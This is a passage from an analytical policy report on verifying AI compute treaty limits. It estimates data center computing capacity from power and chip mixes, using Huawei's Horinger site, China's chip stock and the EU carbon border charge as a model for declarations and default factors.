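With Nvidia hardware, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 2.4 times the computing capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the kind in the NVL72, with 239 MW of IT power and a capacity of 278,000 H100e, or 1.16 H100e per kilowatt. At the same ratio, Horinger would run about 78,000 Blackwell chips with a capacity of 198,000 H100e.

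The estimate of Horinger's compute could also be much lower if the site holds Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with 169 MW of IT power, almost exactly as much as Horinger. Epoch AI assumes that the Zhangbei site holds H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls, and estimates its compute at only 32,000 H100e.

| Chips running on about 170 MW | H100e per kW | H100e |
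|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.19 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 910C with some 910B | 0.48 | 81,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.16 | 198,000 |

Both alternatives fall outside the interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval therefore describes the uncertainty about a site full of Ascend chips and takes little account of the chance that Huawei's buildings contain something else. An observer who knew the site's power exactly but knew nothing about its chips would face a sixfold range, from 32,000 to 198,000. The published interval spans less than a fourfold range, even though it also includes uncertainty about the power.

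By a rough calculation, if 80 percent of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then 90 percent are within a factor of about 1.54. The top of that range is about 2.4 times the bottom, a gap as large as the difference between Ascend chips and B200s. An inspector with access to the site's electricity meters could eliminate most of this uncertainty about power, and much of the uncertainty about how many racks are in use, but the difference between the chips would remain.

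An error about which chips a site uses would also be more dangerous in a treaty than an error in the cooling model, because an operator can swap chips to push the estimate in the direction it prefers. Errors in the cooling model are as likely to favour one party as the other, and they partly cancel over many sites.

### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye put the computing capacity of Colossus 2 at about 14 times that of Horinger. The ratio in megawatts is much smaller.

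| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 13.7 |
| Capacity per kW | 0.48 H100e | 1.18 H100e | 2.5 |

Someone who compared only the power would underestimate SpaceX's lead by a factor of 2.5. With hardware like Horinger's, Huawei would need about 2,300 MW to match Colossus 2. The factor of 2.5 is close to the gap of 2.3 between CloudMatrix and the NVL72, but this is weak confirmation, because the researchers estimated Horinger's computing capacity from the known properties of Ascend chips. If the buildings held other chips, the ratio would be wrong and the calculation would not reveal the error.

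The Colossus 2 figures have a firmer basis because they draw on SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. The S-1 gives both the number of chips and their power. Epoch AI used satellite images to determine when each part of the site began operating and to check the totals. The filing implies about 830 MW for the servers, and the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power.

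The power figure also helps clarify how many chips the filing describes. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a unit containing two Blackwell chips, but people in the industry often use the name for a single chip, so "110,000 GB200 processors" could mean 110,000 chips or 220,000. The filing lists about 210 MW for these processors, or 1.9 kW each. An NVL72 draws 2.0 kW per chip, so SpaceX must mean single chips. The power figure resolved this ambiguity in the declaration only because the chip model was already known.

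Even among American sites, ranking by power can give the wrong order for computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which had only 824 MW, both had more computing capacity than New Carlisle. In what seems to be a later update, Epoch AI raises Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. Colossus 2 then ranks first in both power and computing capacity, with about 18 times Horinger's computing capacity, but its computing capacity per kilowatt is almost unchanged.

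### Whether the case supports the collapse claim

On one reading, Horinger supports the claim that the adjusted cap reduces to chip inventory verification. The researchers estimated P from the cooling equipment, but they could not convert it to computing capacity until they had decided which chips were inside. Depending on the chips they chose, the result could have ranged from 32,000 to 198,000 H100e.

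But the researchers did answer it without entering a building or counting chips. They needed some information about the chips, though not an inventory, and they got it by looking at Huawei's business. The result is good enough for some purposes. For example, even if Horinger's capacity were at the top of the interval, Colossus 2 would still have about 8 times as much, so an American official could tell which site was ahead.

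A treaty needs more precision than that. Suppose it limited the site to 81,000 H100e, and the other party alleged a violation only if the bottom of its interval exceeded the limit. If the interval had the same proportions, the central estimate would have to exceed 182,000 H100e. Huawei could then install about twice what the treaty allowed with little risk of an accusation, and a twofold error is nearly as large as the efficiency gap the adjustment is meant to correct. Better power measurements or better information about the chips would narrow the interval, so this objection has less force against an estimate that includes some metering than against one made entirely from outside.

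The more serious problem is that the inference worked partly because Huawei had no treaty-related reason to mislead outsiders about its chips. Huawei is a single owner that makes its own hardware, it had sold few chip models in the relevant period, and outsiders could estimate its sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the sales database as drawing on financial reports and company disclosures, among other sources. Under an adjusted cap, China would gain from looking inefficient, so Huawei would have a reason to publish less, and a site known for Ascend chips would be a good place to hide more efficient ones.

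Satellites are of little help in detecting false statements about which chips a data center contains. They can expose false claims about construction, because steel frames are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, although a satellite image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations had not yet been laid. The chips in a finished building can't be seen this way. Thermal cameras in orbit, which the Federation suggests as a next step, might measure a building's heat more precisely, but a megawatt of heat from Ascend chips looks the same as a megawatt from Nvidia's.

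Chip scarcity would limit the cheating somewhat. Converting all of Horinger to B200s would take about 78,000 chips that US export controls are meant to keep out of China, and a purchase that large might show up in trade or sales data. A smaller swap would be harder to notice. Giving a tenth of the site's power to B200s would take about 7,800 chips and raise capacity by 14 percent to roughly 93,000 H100e, well inside the existing interval. In either case, protection against cheating depends on monitoring the chip supply. This is a kind of chip accounting, but inspectors could do it at factories and borders without visiting every data center.

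### Whether the building could reveal the chips

Power per unit of floor area might also help identify the chips in a data center. A CloudMatrix system draws about 35 kW per rack, while an NVL72, which is a single rack, draws 145 kW. If operators packed the racks equally tightly, a hall of NVL72s would need about four times as much cooling per square metre as a hall of CloudMatrix systems. An analyst could in principle detect this difference by measuring a building's area and counting its cooling units in satellite images. But this is an inference from the designs of two systems, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would identify chips reliably.

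Density depends a lot on how the operator connects the chips. According to the Uptime Institute, operators pack AI hardware so tightly mainly to link processors closely enough to share data quickly. The same generation of chip can therefore appear in dense racks or in ordinary servers, and an operator with something to hide could leave more space between racks.

Two buildings at Horinger suggest that a moderate difference in power density is weak evidence of which chip model a building holds. Buildings 4 and 5 stand in the same zone, look nearly identical and, on Cottier and Bye's assumptions, hold only 910Cs, yet the database assigns about 45 MW to one and 83 MW to the other. An operator can spread racks out more easily than squeeze more power into them, so a low density would not rule out Nvidia chips, but a very high density might still be evidence against a declaration of CloudMatrix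 systems.

Pictures taken during construction could help a little. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of a hall's foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. Combined with an estimate of the building's power, this could give a rough figure for power per rack, which is more informative than power per square metre. But the figure would describe the building as planned, and the operator can replace the racks later without changing the foundations.

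### Cloud companies and mixed hardware

The method becomes less reliable when the owner buys chips from several companies or the analyst doesn't know who the owner is. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia run by the data center company VNET, with chips "possibly" owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, assuming the chips are 910Cs. If they were H20s, the same power would give only about 42,000 H100e at the ratio from Zhangbei, so a wrong guess about the tenant could produce a threefold error.

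Even with the chip model fixed, the conversion between power and compute varies somewhat. The VNET figures work out to 0.56 H100e per kilowatt, about 17 percent more than Horinger's 0.48, although the two sites supposedly run on almost the same hardware. Horinger has too few 910Bs to explain the difference. Some of it presumably comes from how the researchers estimated power or chip numbers at each site, but under a treaty it would amount to tens of megawatts.

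Many sites in China have this problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data center facilities run by over 60 companies. The largest cloud company leases a fifth of national capacity, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, so they don't publish the reports that listed companies must. Published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. To repeat the Horinger exercise at a leased building, an analyst would have to identify the tenant before examining its chip purchases.

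Knowing the owner may not be enough either. Horinger was tractable because Huawei designs its own AI chips. Google does too, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site holds four kinds of Google's chips, called TPUs, from several generations. It projects that by 2028 the site's power will grow by two thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, while its capacity more than quadruples, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. An efficiency factor fixed today would miss most of that growth in capacity.

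Even the power of Amazon's data centers can be hard to estimate, because the company's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

When Epoch AI doesn't know what hardware a site uses, it usually infers it from the chips the owner had recently acquired. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. This is a sensible guess about a typical building, but a company with several kinds of chip can put its newest ones in one building and its oldest in another, and purchase records don't show which went where. The records are more useful for estimating the company's total compute, because if analysts assign too many new chips to one building, they will assign too few to the others, and much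 of the error cancels out when they add the buildings together.

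## One factor per country: China's mixed stock of AI chips

An analyst who puts some of Huawei's chips in the wrong building can still get Huawei's total right. A treaty could take advantage of this by setting one efficiency factor for a whole country, without trying to find out what each site holds. This fleet-average factor is the power-weighted average efficiency, ē, of all the country's AI chips. If the country has N₁ chips of model 1, each of which delivers h₁ H100e and draws p₁ kilowatts at full load (including its share of the server and the network), N₂ chips of model 2, and so on, the factor is

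f = (N₁h₁ + N₂h₂ + …) / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …)

The counts come from production, import and sales records, and h and p come from tests on one machine of each kind. The formula doesn't use the chips' locations.

A country might have 1,000 MW of IT power, with 80 percent of it in CloudMatrix systems and 20 percent in NVL72s. By Cottier and Bye's chip ratings, the CloudMatrix systems deliver 0.52 H100e per kilowatt and the NVL72s deliver 1.24. The country's factor is then 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 0.664, which gives it about 664,000 H100e.

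Because the factor f is a ratio, it can be accurate even when the chip count is quite inaccurate. If the records miss 30 percent of every model, f stays the same, since the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same proportion. The meters measure the size of the fleet, so the records only have to show each model's share of it.

### What China's stock contains

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in two parts in spring 2026, attempts a full count. The first part adds up the chips that Chinese companies have made, bought, smuggled or rented and rates them by their 8-bit speed.

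| Source | Chips | H100e | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | |
| Other Chinese makers | about 1.2 million | 204,000 | |
| *All Chinese makers* | about 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | |
| Other legal imports | 471,000 | 239,000 | |
| *All legal imports* | about 2 million | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
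| Smuggled chips | about 380,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but only about 1.8 million H100e is in China. The rented chips draw their power in Malaysia and other countries, so they would count toward the host countries' power caps, and a Chinese fleet average must exclude them. Including them would raise the average, since the clusters in Southeast Asia contain some of the newest American chips.

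Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's total implies about an eighth. The estimates differ mostly in what they count, as Epoch AI leaves out smuggled and rented chips and includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware in its Chinese category.

The figures for Huawei are less certain than they look. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 Ascends, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI settled on about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Even with a correct count, capacity would be somewhat uncertain, because "910B" covers several variants whose 16-bit speeds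 range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

Among the other Chinese makers, ChinaTalk attributes 470,000 chips to Alibaba's T-Head, 200,000 to Baidu's Kunlunxin, 170,000 to Cambricon and 160,000 to Hygon. Cambricon is the easiest to check because it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its annual report gives 117,436 chips sold in 2025, and Epoch AI calculates from the revenue figures that about 110,000 of these were its main data center chip, the Siyuan 590.

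The estimate for smuggled chips has a wider range than that for any other group in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, using two methods. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations, then scales up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. That assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and plausible values range from 10 to 80 percent. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. The first method gives 530,000 H100e and the second gives 700,000, which is decent agreement given how rough the inputs are.

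The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works from demand instead. It estimates that serving China's users and training its models takes at least 558,000 H100e, then divides by 20 percent, a guess at the share of China's fleet in use at any moment. The result is 2.8 million H100e, the same as in the first part. But the match is weak evidence, because a guess of 10 percent would have given 5.6 million and one of 30 percent 1.9 million. A count of workloads couldn't give a fleet average anyway, because it doesn't show which chips run them.

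### The H20

A treaty that sorted chips by maker, with one factor for Nvidia and another for Huawei, would give badly wrong results for China's stock. The most common Nvidia chip in China is the weakened H20, which Nvidia sold there until April 2025. It has about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the H200, the full-strength chip of the same generation. Epoch AI reports Bernstein's figures for total processing performance as 2,368 for the H20, 4,493 for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 5,120 for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

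The H20 also performs poorly per watt. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.19 H100e per kilowatt for the Zhangbei site implies about 0.8 kW of IT power for each H20. The 910C delivers about 0.53 H100e per kilowatt, or 2.8 times as much. The ranking doesn't depend on that one site, because to match the 910C, an H20 and its share of the server would have to run on 0.28 kW, less than a fifth of what an H100 needs.

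That last comparison uses figures from CoreWeave, an American cloud company that discloses both its chip numbers and its power. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips, nearly all H100s and H200s, and 290 MW, which Epoch AI converts to 1.47 kW per chip. This is 0.68 H100e per kilowatt, well below the round figure of 1 that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI puts the B200 at 2.08 kW, or 1.20 H100e per kilowatt. Three Nvidia chips therefore cover a sixfold range in efficiency, and both of Huawei's 910s fall within it. The B300, which replaced the B200, has the same H100e rating but draws 2.26 kW, so it is slightly less efficient on this measure.

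ChinaTalk points out that H100e undervalues the H20, which has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. If a treaty counted memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the 1.5 million H20s would probably raise China's factor instead of lowering it.

### A rough average for China

These figures are enough for a first estimate of China's factor. They don't include the 910B's power, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a calculation that two million 910B dies would make one million 910Cs. Each 910C therefore contains two 910B dies, so the table gives the 910B half the 910C's power. For smuggled chips, the table uses Epoch AI's median estimate and roughly its mix of chips, mostly H100s in 2024 and an even split between H100s and B200s in 2025. The table also uses the H100's power for the H800, a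 version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023.

| Chips | H100e | kW per chip | MW | H100e per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 0.79 | 1,180 | 0.19 |
| Ascend 910B | 202,000 | 0.73 | 440 | 0.46 |
| Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 1.46 | 950 | 0.53 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.47 | 170 | 0.68 |
| Smuggled chips | 663,000 | 1.66 | 770 | 0.86 |
| Total | 1,704,000 | | 3,510 | 0.49 |

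The average comes to 0.49 H100e per kilowatt. The H20s provide 13 percent of the capacity and use a third of the power.

Some of the largest uncertainties in the counts hardly affect the factor. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ fourfold, but its chips are close to the average, so removing every Ascend from the table would lower the factor only to 0.47. Smuggled chips matter more because they are much better than the average. The factor would be 0.43 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and 0.57 at the top, a 1.3-fold difference, though the range itself is more than fivefold. If the treaty used 0.49 and the true factor was 0.57, China would have about 18 percent more capacity than agreed. That error is tolerable for a treaty about national totals, and much smaller than the twofold errors possible at a single site.

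The table leaves out the older Nvidia imports and the 1.2 million chips from smaller Chinese makers because good power figures are lacking. Including the smaller makers' chips would probably lower the average. They deliver about 0.17 H100e each, so each would have to draw less than 0.35 kW, including its share of the server's power, to reach the average of 0.49 H100e per kW.

A more awkward problem is that the table counts chips that companies acquired, while the meters measure only chips that are switched on. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct chips that have burned out, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, an assumption it concedes may be wrong. The factor would be unaffected if the same share of every model, say a tenth, were in storage or scrapped, but it would be wrong if the idle chips were mostly of one kind.

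### Tracing chips to countries, owners and sites

The strongest argument for the fleet average is that researchers know far more about who bought chips than about where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be matched to the company that owns them. (The unit is probably H100 equivalents rather than chips, since the numbers agree with Epoch AI's totals in H100e.) Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts only as a group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only about 15 percent of the total.

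For a fleet average, knowing that a chip belongs to "a Chinese customer" is as useful as knowing the company's name. The owner's country is known for 16.8 million of the 20.2 million, or 83 percent, and the building for 15 percent. The 15 percent is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large and visible buildings. The 83 percent overstates how many chips can be placed in a country, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips and not where they are, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI thinks that most chips with Chinese owners are in China, so the error is probably larger for an American fleet average than for a Chinese one.

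The 3.36 million H100e with smaller or unknown owners also presumably include most of the chips that smugglers took to China, because Nvidia first sold those chips to other buyers. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a fifth of the 3.36 million are in China.

Official records can be wrong about the buyer in other ways. Most of the processor dies in the 910B and 910C came from Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all the world's most advanced chips, as Patel and colleagues point out, and the memory came from Samsung in South Korea. Government officials believe that TSMC made more than two million of the dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report summarised by Tom's Hardware. If so, TSMC's records would have shown the right number of dies but the wrong customer, making Huawei's output hard for outsiders to track even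 though the dies and memory came from foreign suppliers. Trade statistics have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A treaty would make these records better in some ways and worse in others. Producers could give inspectors access to their books, which none of them gives ChinaTalk or Epoch AI. But China would have a new reason to hide its smuggled chips, because each one it declared would raise its factor and cut the megawatts it is allowed. Declaring them would also mean admitting that it had evaded American export controls.

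### Updating the factor

China's average will change as Huawei makes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, consisting of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 more 910Cs. The new chips add up to 880,000 H100e, more than the total for all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count.

The 950s' effect on the factor depends on how much power each chip draws, which could be settled by measuring one machine. The building at Horinger that is due to hold 950DTs would provide 0.27 H100e per kilowatt, on Epoch AI's projection. If all the 950s ran at that rate, Huawei's 2026 output would bring the rough average down from 0.49 to 0.42. But 0.27 implies about 1.8 kW per chip, more than a 910C draws, even though the 950 has smaller dies, so the building may have power to spare. If the 950 matched the 910C's performance per watt, the average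 would rise very slightly, to 0.50.

American export policy could change the average more than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so these chips would add 3 million H100e, at about 0.68 H100e per kilowatt, to the stock in the table and raise the factor to 0.59. The three million exports are a scenario rather than a forecast, since in the spring ChinaTalk described China's H200 orders as being in regulatory limbo.

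A factor of 0.59 instead of 0.49 would cut China's power limit by 18 percent. Under a single national factor, the cut would apply to everyone. A company that ran only Ascends and had bought nothing new could lose power because a competitor had imported H200s. Beijing could divide the megawatts differently among companies, but it would then need to know which chips each company had, even if the treaty did not require an inventory.

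The cap itself would also change the average. When power is limited, the sensible way to add computing capacity is to switch off the chips that do the least computation per watt, which in China are the H20s. Removing them all from the table raises the average from 0.49 to 0.63, even if no new chips enter the country. Import and production records would not show this change because they don't cover retirements. The treaty would need some evidence of disposal, such as certificates of destruction, or a rule that drops each model from the average after a fixed number of years. A fixed rule would be easy to apply, but it would give operators an incentive to retire inefficient chips slightly before the date it set.

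Updating the factor frequently would limit the damage. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, which suggests quarterly updates for its chips, though chips start work weeks or months after they are sold. Between updates, a party gains by bringing in its most efficient chips just after a recalculation, since they then run under the old factor for as long as possible.

### Who would calculate it

Each government knows its own stock of chips best but has a reason to understate how efficient those chips are. A neutral body working from public information would have no such bias, but could still be badly wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, partly on the evidence of two large data centers. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 80 percent too high. Epoch AI came closer with Nvidia, which publishes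 much more about its sales: its model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive reported.

Even an honest official declaration can be ambiguous. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. Calculating China's factor from either figure would also require knowing how much power the same chips draw.

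The most workable arrangement is probably a joint technical body that receives production and sales records from the chipmakers and their suppliers, and publishes one figure for each country. Until now, foreign companies have held many of the relevant records for Chinese chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign dies and memory in 2026, and then to depend mainly on two Chinese companies, SMIC for dies and CXMT for memory, along with whatever memory it can smuggle. A joint body that started work in 2027 would therefore need to inspect factories in China. There are few of them, so this is a much smaller demand than access to every data center.

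### Errors at single sites

Even if the joint body calculates a country's factor perfectly, that factor will be wrong for nearly every building. In the country with 80 percent of its power in CloudMatrix systems and 20 percent in NVL72s, the factor of 0.66 gives the right national total and implies that a 100 MW site has 66,400 H100e. A site that holds only NVL72s has 124,000, almost 1.9 times as much, and one that holds only CloudMatrix systems has 52,000, about 0.8 times as much. The spread is wider with the rough average for China, a factor of 0.49. A site full of B200s would have about 2.5 times the capacity that factor implies, and a site full of H20s about 0.4 times.

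This does no harm if the treaty limits only the country's total, because moving a chip from one site to another changes the capacity of both sites but not the sum. It becomes a problem if the limit applies to individual sites, or only to sites above a certain size. Suppose the cap covers the country's largest sites, which total 500 MW, and exempts the other 500 MW. At the average mix, the large sites would have 332,000 H100e. If the operators move all 200 MW of NVL72s into them and fill the rest with CloudMatrix systems, the large sites would have 404,000 H100e, or 22 percent more, at the same power and under the same factor.

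Operators have good reasons to sort their chips in this way even without a treaty. According to ChinaTalk, training the most advanced models in China takes the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, while weaker ones can serve users. The sites most important for a treaty to limit are therefore likely to be well above the national average in efficiency. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes them harder to use in large clusters and may limit this sorting. They also tend to arrive in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, according to Epoch AI, although the largest alleged scheme involved about 80,000 chips.

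Aguirre proposes limiting any single facility to about 101,000 H100e. With a national factor of 0.66, that limit becomes a power cap of 152 MW. But a 152 MW site full of NVL72s would have about 189,000 H100e, almost twice the limit. The country in the example already owns enough NVL72s to fill such a site and would only have to move them from its other data centers. An auditor who checked every production, import and sales record would still find the national factor correct.

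## Declared chip mixes: default factors and the EU carbon border charge

A treaty that limits individual sites could give each one its own efficiency factor, calculated from the chips its operator declares. If the declarations are true, this would remove the errors caused by applying a national average to single sites.

### What an operator would declare

The declaration has to contain enough to calculate the site's computing capacity and its power at full load. For a site with 100 MW of IT power and nothing but CloudMatrix systems, it might look like this:

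| Entry | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Chip model and system | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 |
| Number of systems | 179, with 68,736 chips |
| Power per system at full load | 559 kW |
| Performance per system | 292 H100e |
| Location | Hall and row of each system |
| Dates of change | Installation date of each system, and date of the next planned addition or removal |

The operator would supply the counts, locations and dates. Power and performance figures should come from a joint test of one machine of each kind, because an operator gains by overstating power or understating performance.

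The site's factor is its total capacity divided by its total power:

(179 × 292) / (179 × 559) = 0.52 H100e per kW

A site with several kinds of system adds them up above and below the line. With 125 CloudMatrix systems and 207 of Nvidia's NVL72s, which provide 180 H100e and draw 145 kW each, the factor is

(125 × 292 + 207 × 180) / (125 × 559 + 207 × 145) = 0.74 H100e per kW

The dates matter because the treaty limits capacity at every moment. If operators reported only once a year, an operator that swapped racks in March could exceed the limit until the next report. The treaty should therefore require operators to give notice before switching on a new system.

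### What a power meter can check

Suppose the operator declares the first of these sites and builds the second.

| | Declared | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix systems | 179 | 125 |
| NVL72 systems | 0 | 207 |
| IT power at full load | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Computing capacity | 52,000 H100e | 74,000 H100e |

About 30 percent of the power now feeds NVL72s, and the site has 41 percent more capacity than the operator declared. The two power totals differ by less than 0.2 percent.

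A better meter would not solve this. If A is the number of CloudMatrix systems and B the number of NVL72s, a full-load reading of 100 MW shows only that

559 × A + 145 × B = 100,000 kW

This single equation has two unknowns, so many mixes satisfy it to within about a rack, from 179 CloudMatrix systems and no NVL72s to 690 NVL72s and no CloudMatrix systems. The mixes range in capacity from 52,000 to 124,000 H100e.

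The meter can still expose a false total. If it shows 120 MW at a site with 100 MW of declared hardware, the operator must have left out at least 20 MW of equipment. A reading at or below the declared total doesn't rule out undeclared chips, since the operator could be running them while some of the declared chips sit idle.

Inspectors might try to measure efficiency directly by having the operator run a set computation and dividing the work done by the energy used. The result would show that the site can do at least that much work per joule, but inspectors need to know that it can't do more. Operators under an adjusted cap want to look inefficient, and they can easily run the test slowly or only on their worst chips.

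Meters on individual racks could detect the higher power density of NVL72s, but an operator could disguise it by spreading the chips out. Inspectors would also need access to the halls to check that the meters were on the right cables, and with that access they could inspect the racks directly.

### How the EU prices carbon at its border

The European Union has a similar problem with imported steel. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the greenhouse gases released in making certain goods, mainly steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers. The aim is to stop production moving to countries where emitting carbon costs less. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of steel, but the steel looks the same whether it came from a clean plant or a dirty one. The charge therefore depends on a product of two numbers:

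embedded emissions = tonnes of goods × emissions per tonne

Tonnes of imported goods correspond to megawatts under a power cap, and emissions per tonne correspond to H100e per kilowatt. Importers and data center operators both benefit from a low factor, because importers pay less and operators get more megawatts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), as amended in October 2025, lets importers of everything except electricity establish the second number either by proving the actual emissions of the plant that made the goods or by using a default value, which requires no evidence from the plant. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* that importers can now choose freely between the two, whereas default values were only a fallback during the trial period that ended in 2025.

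The default for each product is the average emission intensity of the exporting country plus a mark-up. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* gives the mark-up as 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028. If the EU has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest intensities.

To see the effect, suppose a country's plants emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and one cleaner plant emits 1.5. An importer of 1,000 tonnes from that plant would have to account for 2,200 tonnes of emissions at the 2026 default and 2,600 at the 2028 default, but only 1,500 with proof. (The importer then deducts an amount for the free emission permits that EU producers still receive.)

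The European Commission explained the mark-up in the preamble to its regulation on default values, which the Norwegian legal database Europalov reproduces in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). Some plants emit more than their country's average, and without a mark-up their customers could use the default to pay for less than the true emissions. The Commission did not trust foreign plant data enough to measure this spread, so it used the spread among EU plants. To keep importers from gaining by claiming not to know where an input material came from, it assigns materials of unknown origin the default of the country with the highest emissions.

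Private verifiers, approved by the accreditation bodies of EU member states, check actual emissions. EU rules normally require a verifier to visit the plant. The verifier reports on the plant's direct emissions, output of each product, energy flows and quantities of input materials, and must find "with reasonable assurance" that there are no material errors. Separately, customs authorities send the Commission the quantity, type and origin of each importer's goods, and the Commission compares these with its registry. The Commission can detect a false tonnage this way but not false emissions per tonne, just as a power meter can be used to detect a false total for power use but not a false chip mix.

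When authorities calculate the penalty for an importer who handed over too few certificates, they also use default values to work out the number owed, even if the importer can prove that the goods came from a clean plant.

### The first year of the charge

Nobody yet knows how well the verification works. Importers must use emissions averaged over the whole of 2026, so verifiers cannot do the substantive work until the year is over (EUROMETAL, *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*). Verifiers could enter the registry from September 2026 and will issue their first reports in it from January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*, 2026). The first annual declarations are due by 30 September 2027. The Commission phased in the mark-up partly because it expected too few verifiers at the start.

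The default values have been in use for longer, and the first version contained errors. The EU published the tables, which run to more than 2,400 pages, on 31 December 2025, and they applied from the next day, according to Finnish Customs' *Implementing Regulation on determining default values for the CBAM into force* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission corrected them retroactively. Several steel values for Taiwan were wrong, and entries for Zambia, Zimbabwe and a few other countries were missing, which left their exporters with a general default at least as high as their own should have been. According to the preamble to the correction, in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), the errors came from hurried transcription. A table for AI chips would be much shorter, covering perhaps a few dozen models, but a mistake in it could amount to hundreds of megawatts.

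China objected as soon as the charge took effect. MLex's *China calls EU CBAM discriminatory, vows measures against unfair trade rules* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the defaults for Chinese goods very high and said they would rise every year for three years. According to S&P Global, the Commission says the charge complies with world trade rules and does not discriminate. The sums are large enough to explain the complaint. Caixin Global's *China threatens EU after carbon border tax takes effect* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Fastmarkets that default values would add about 144 euros to the cost of a ton of Chinese steel slab.

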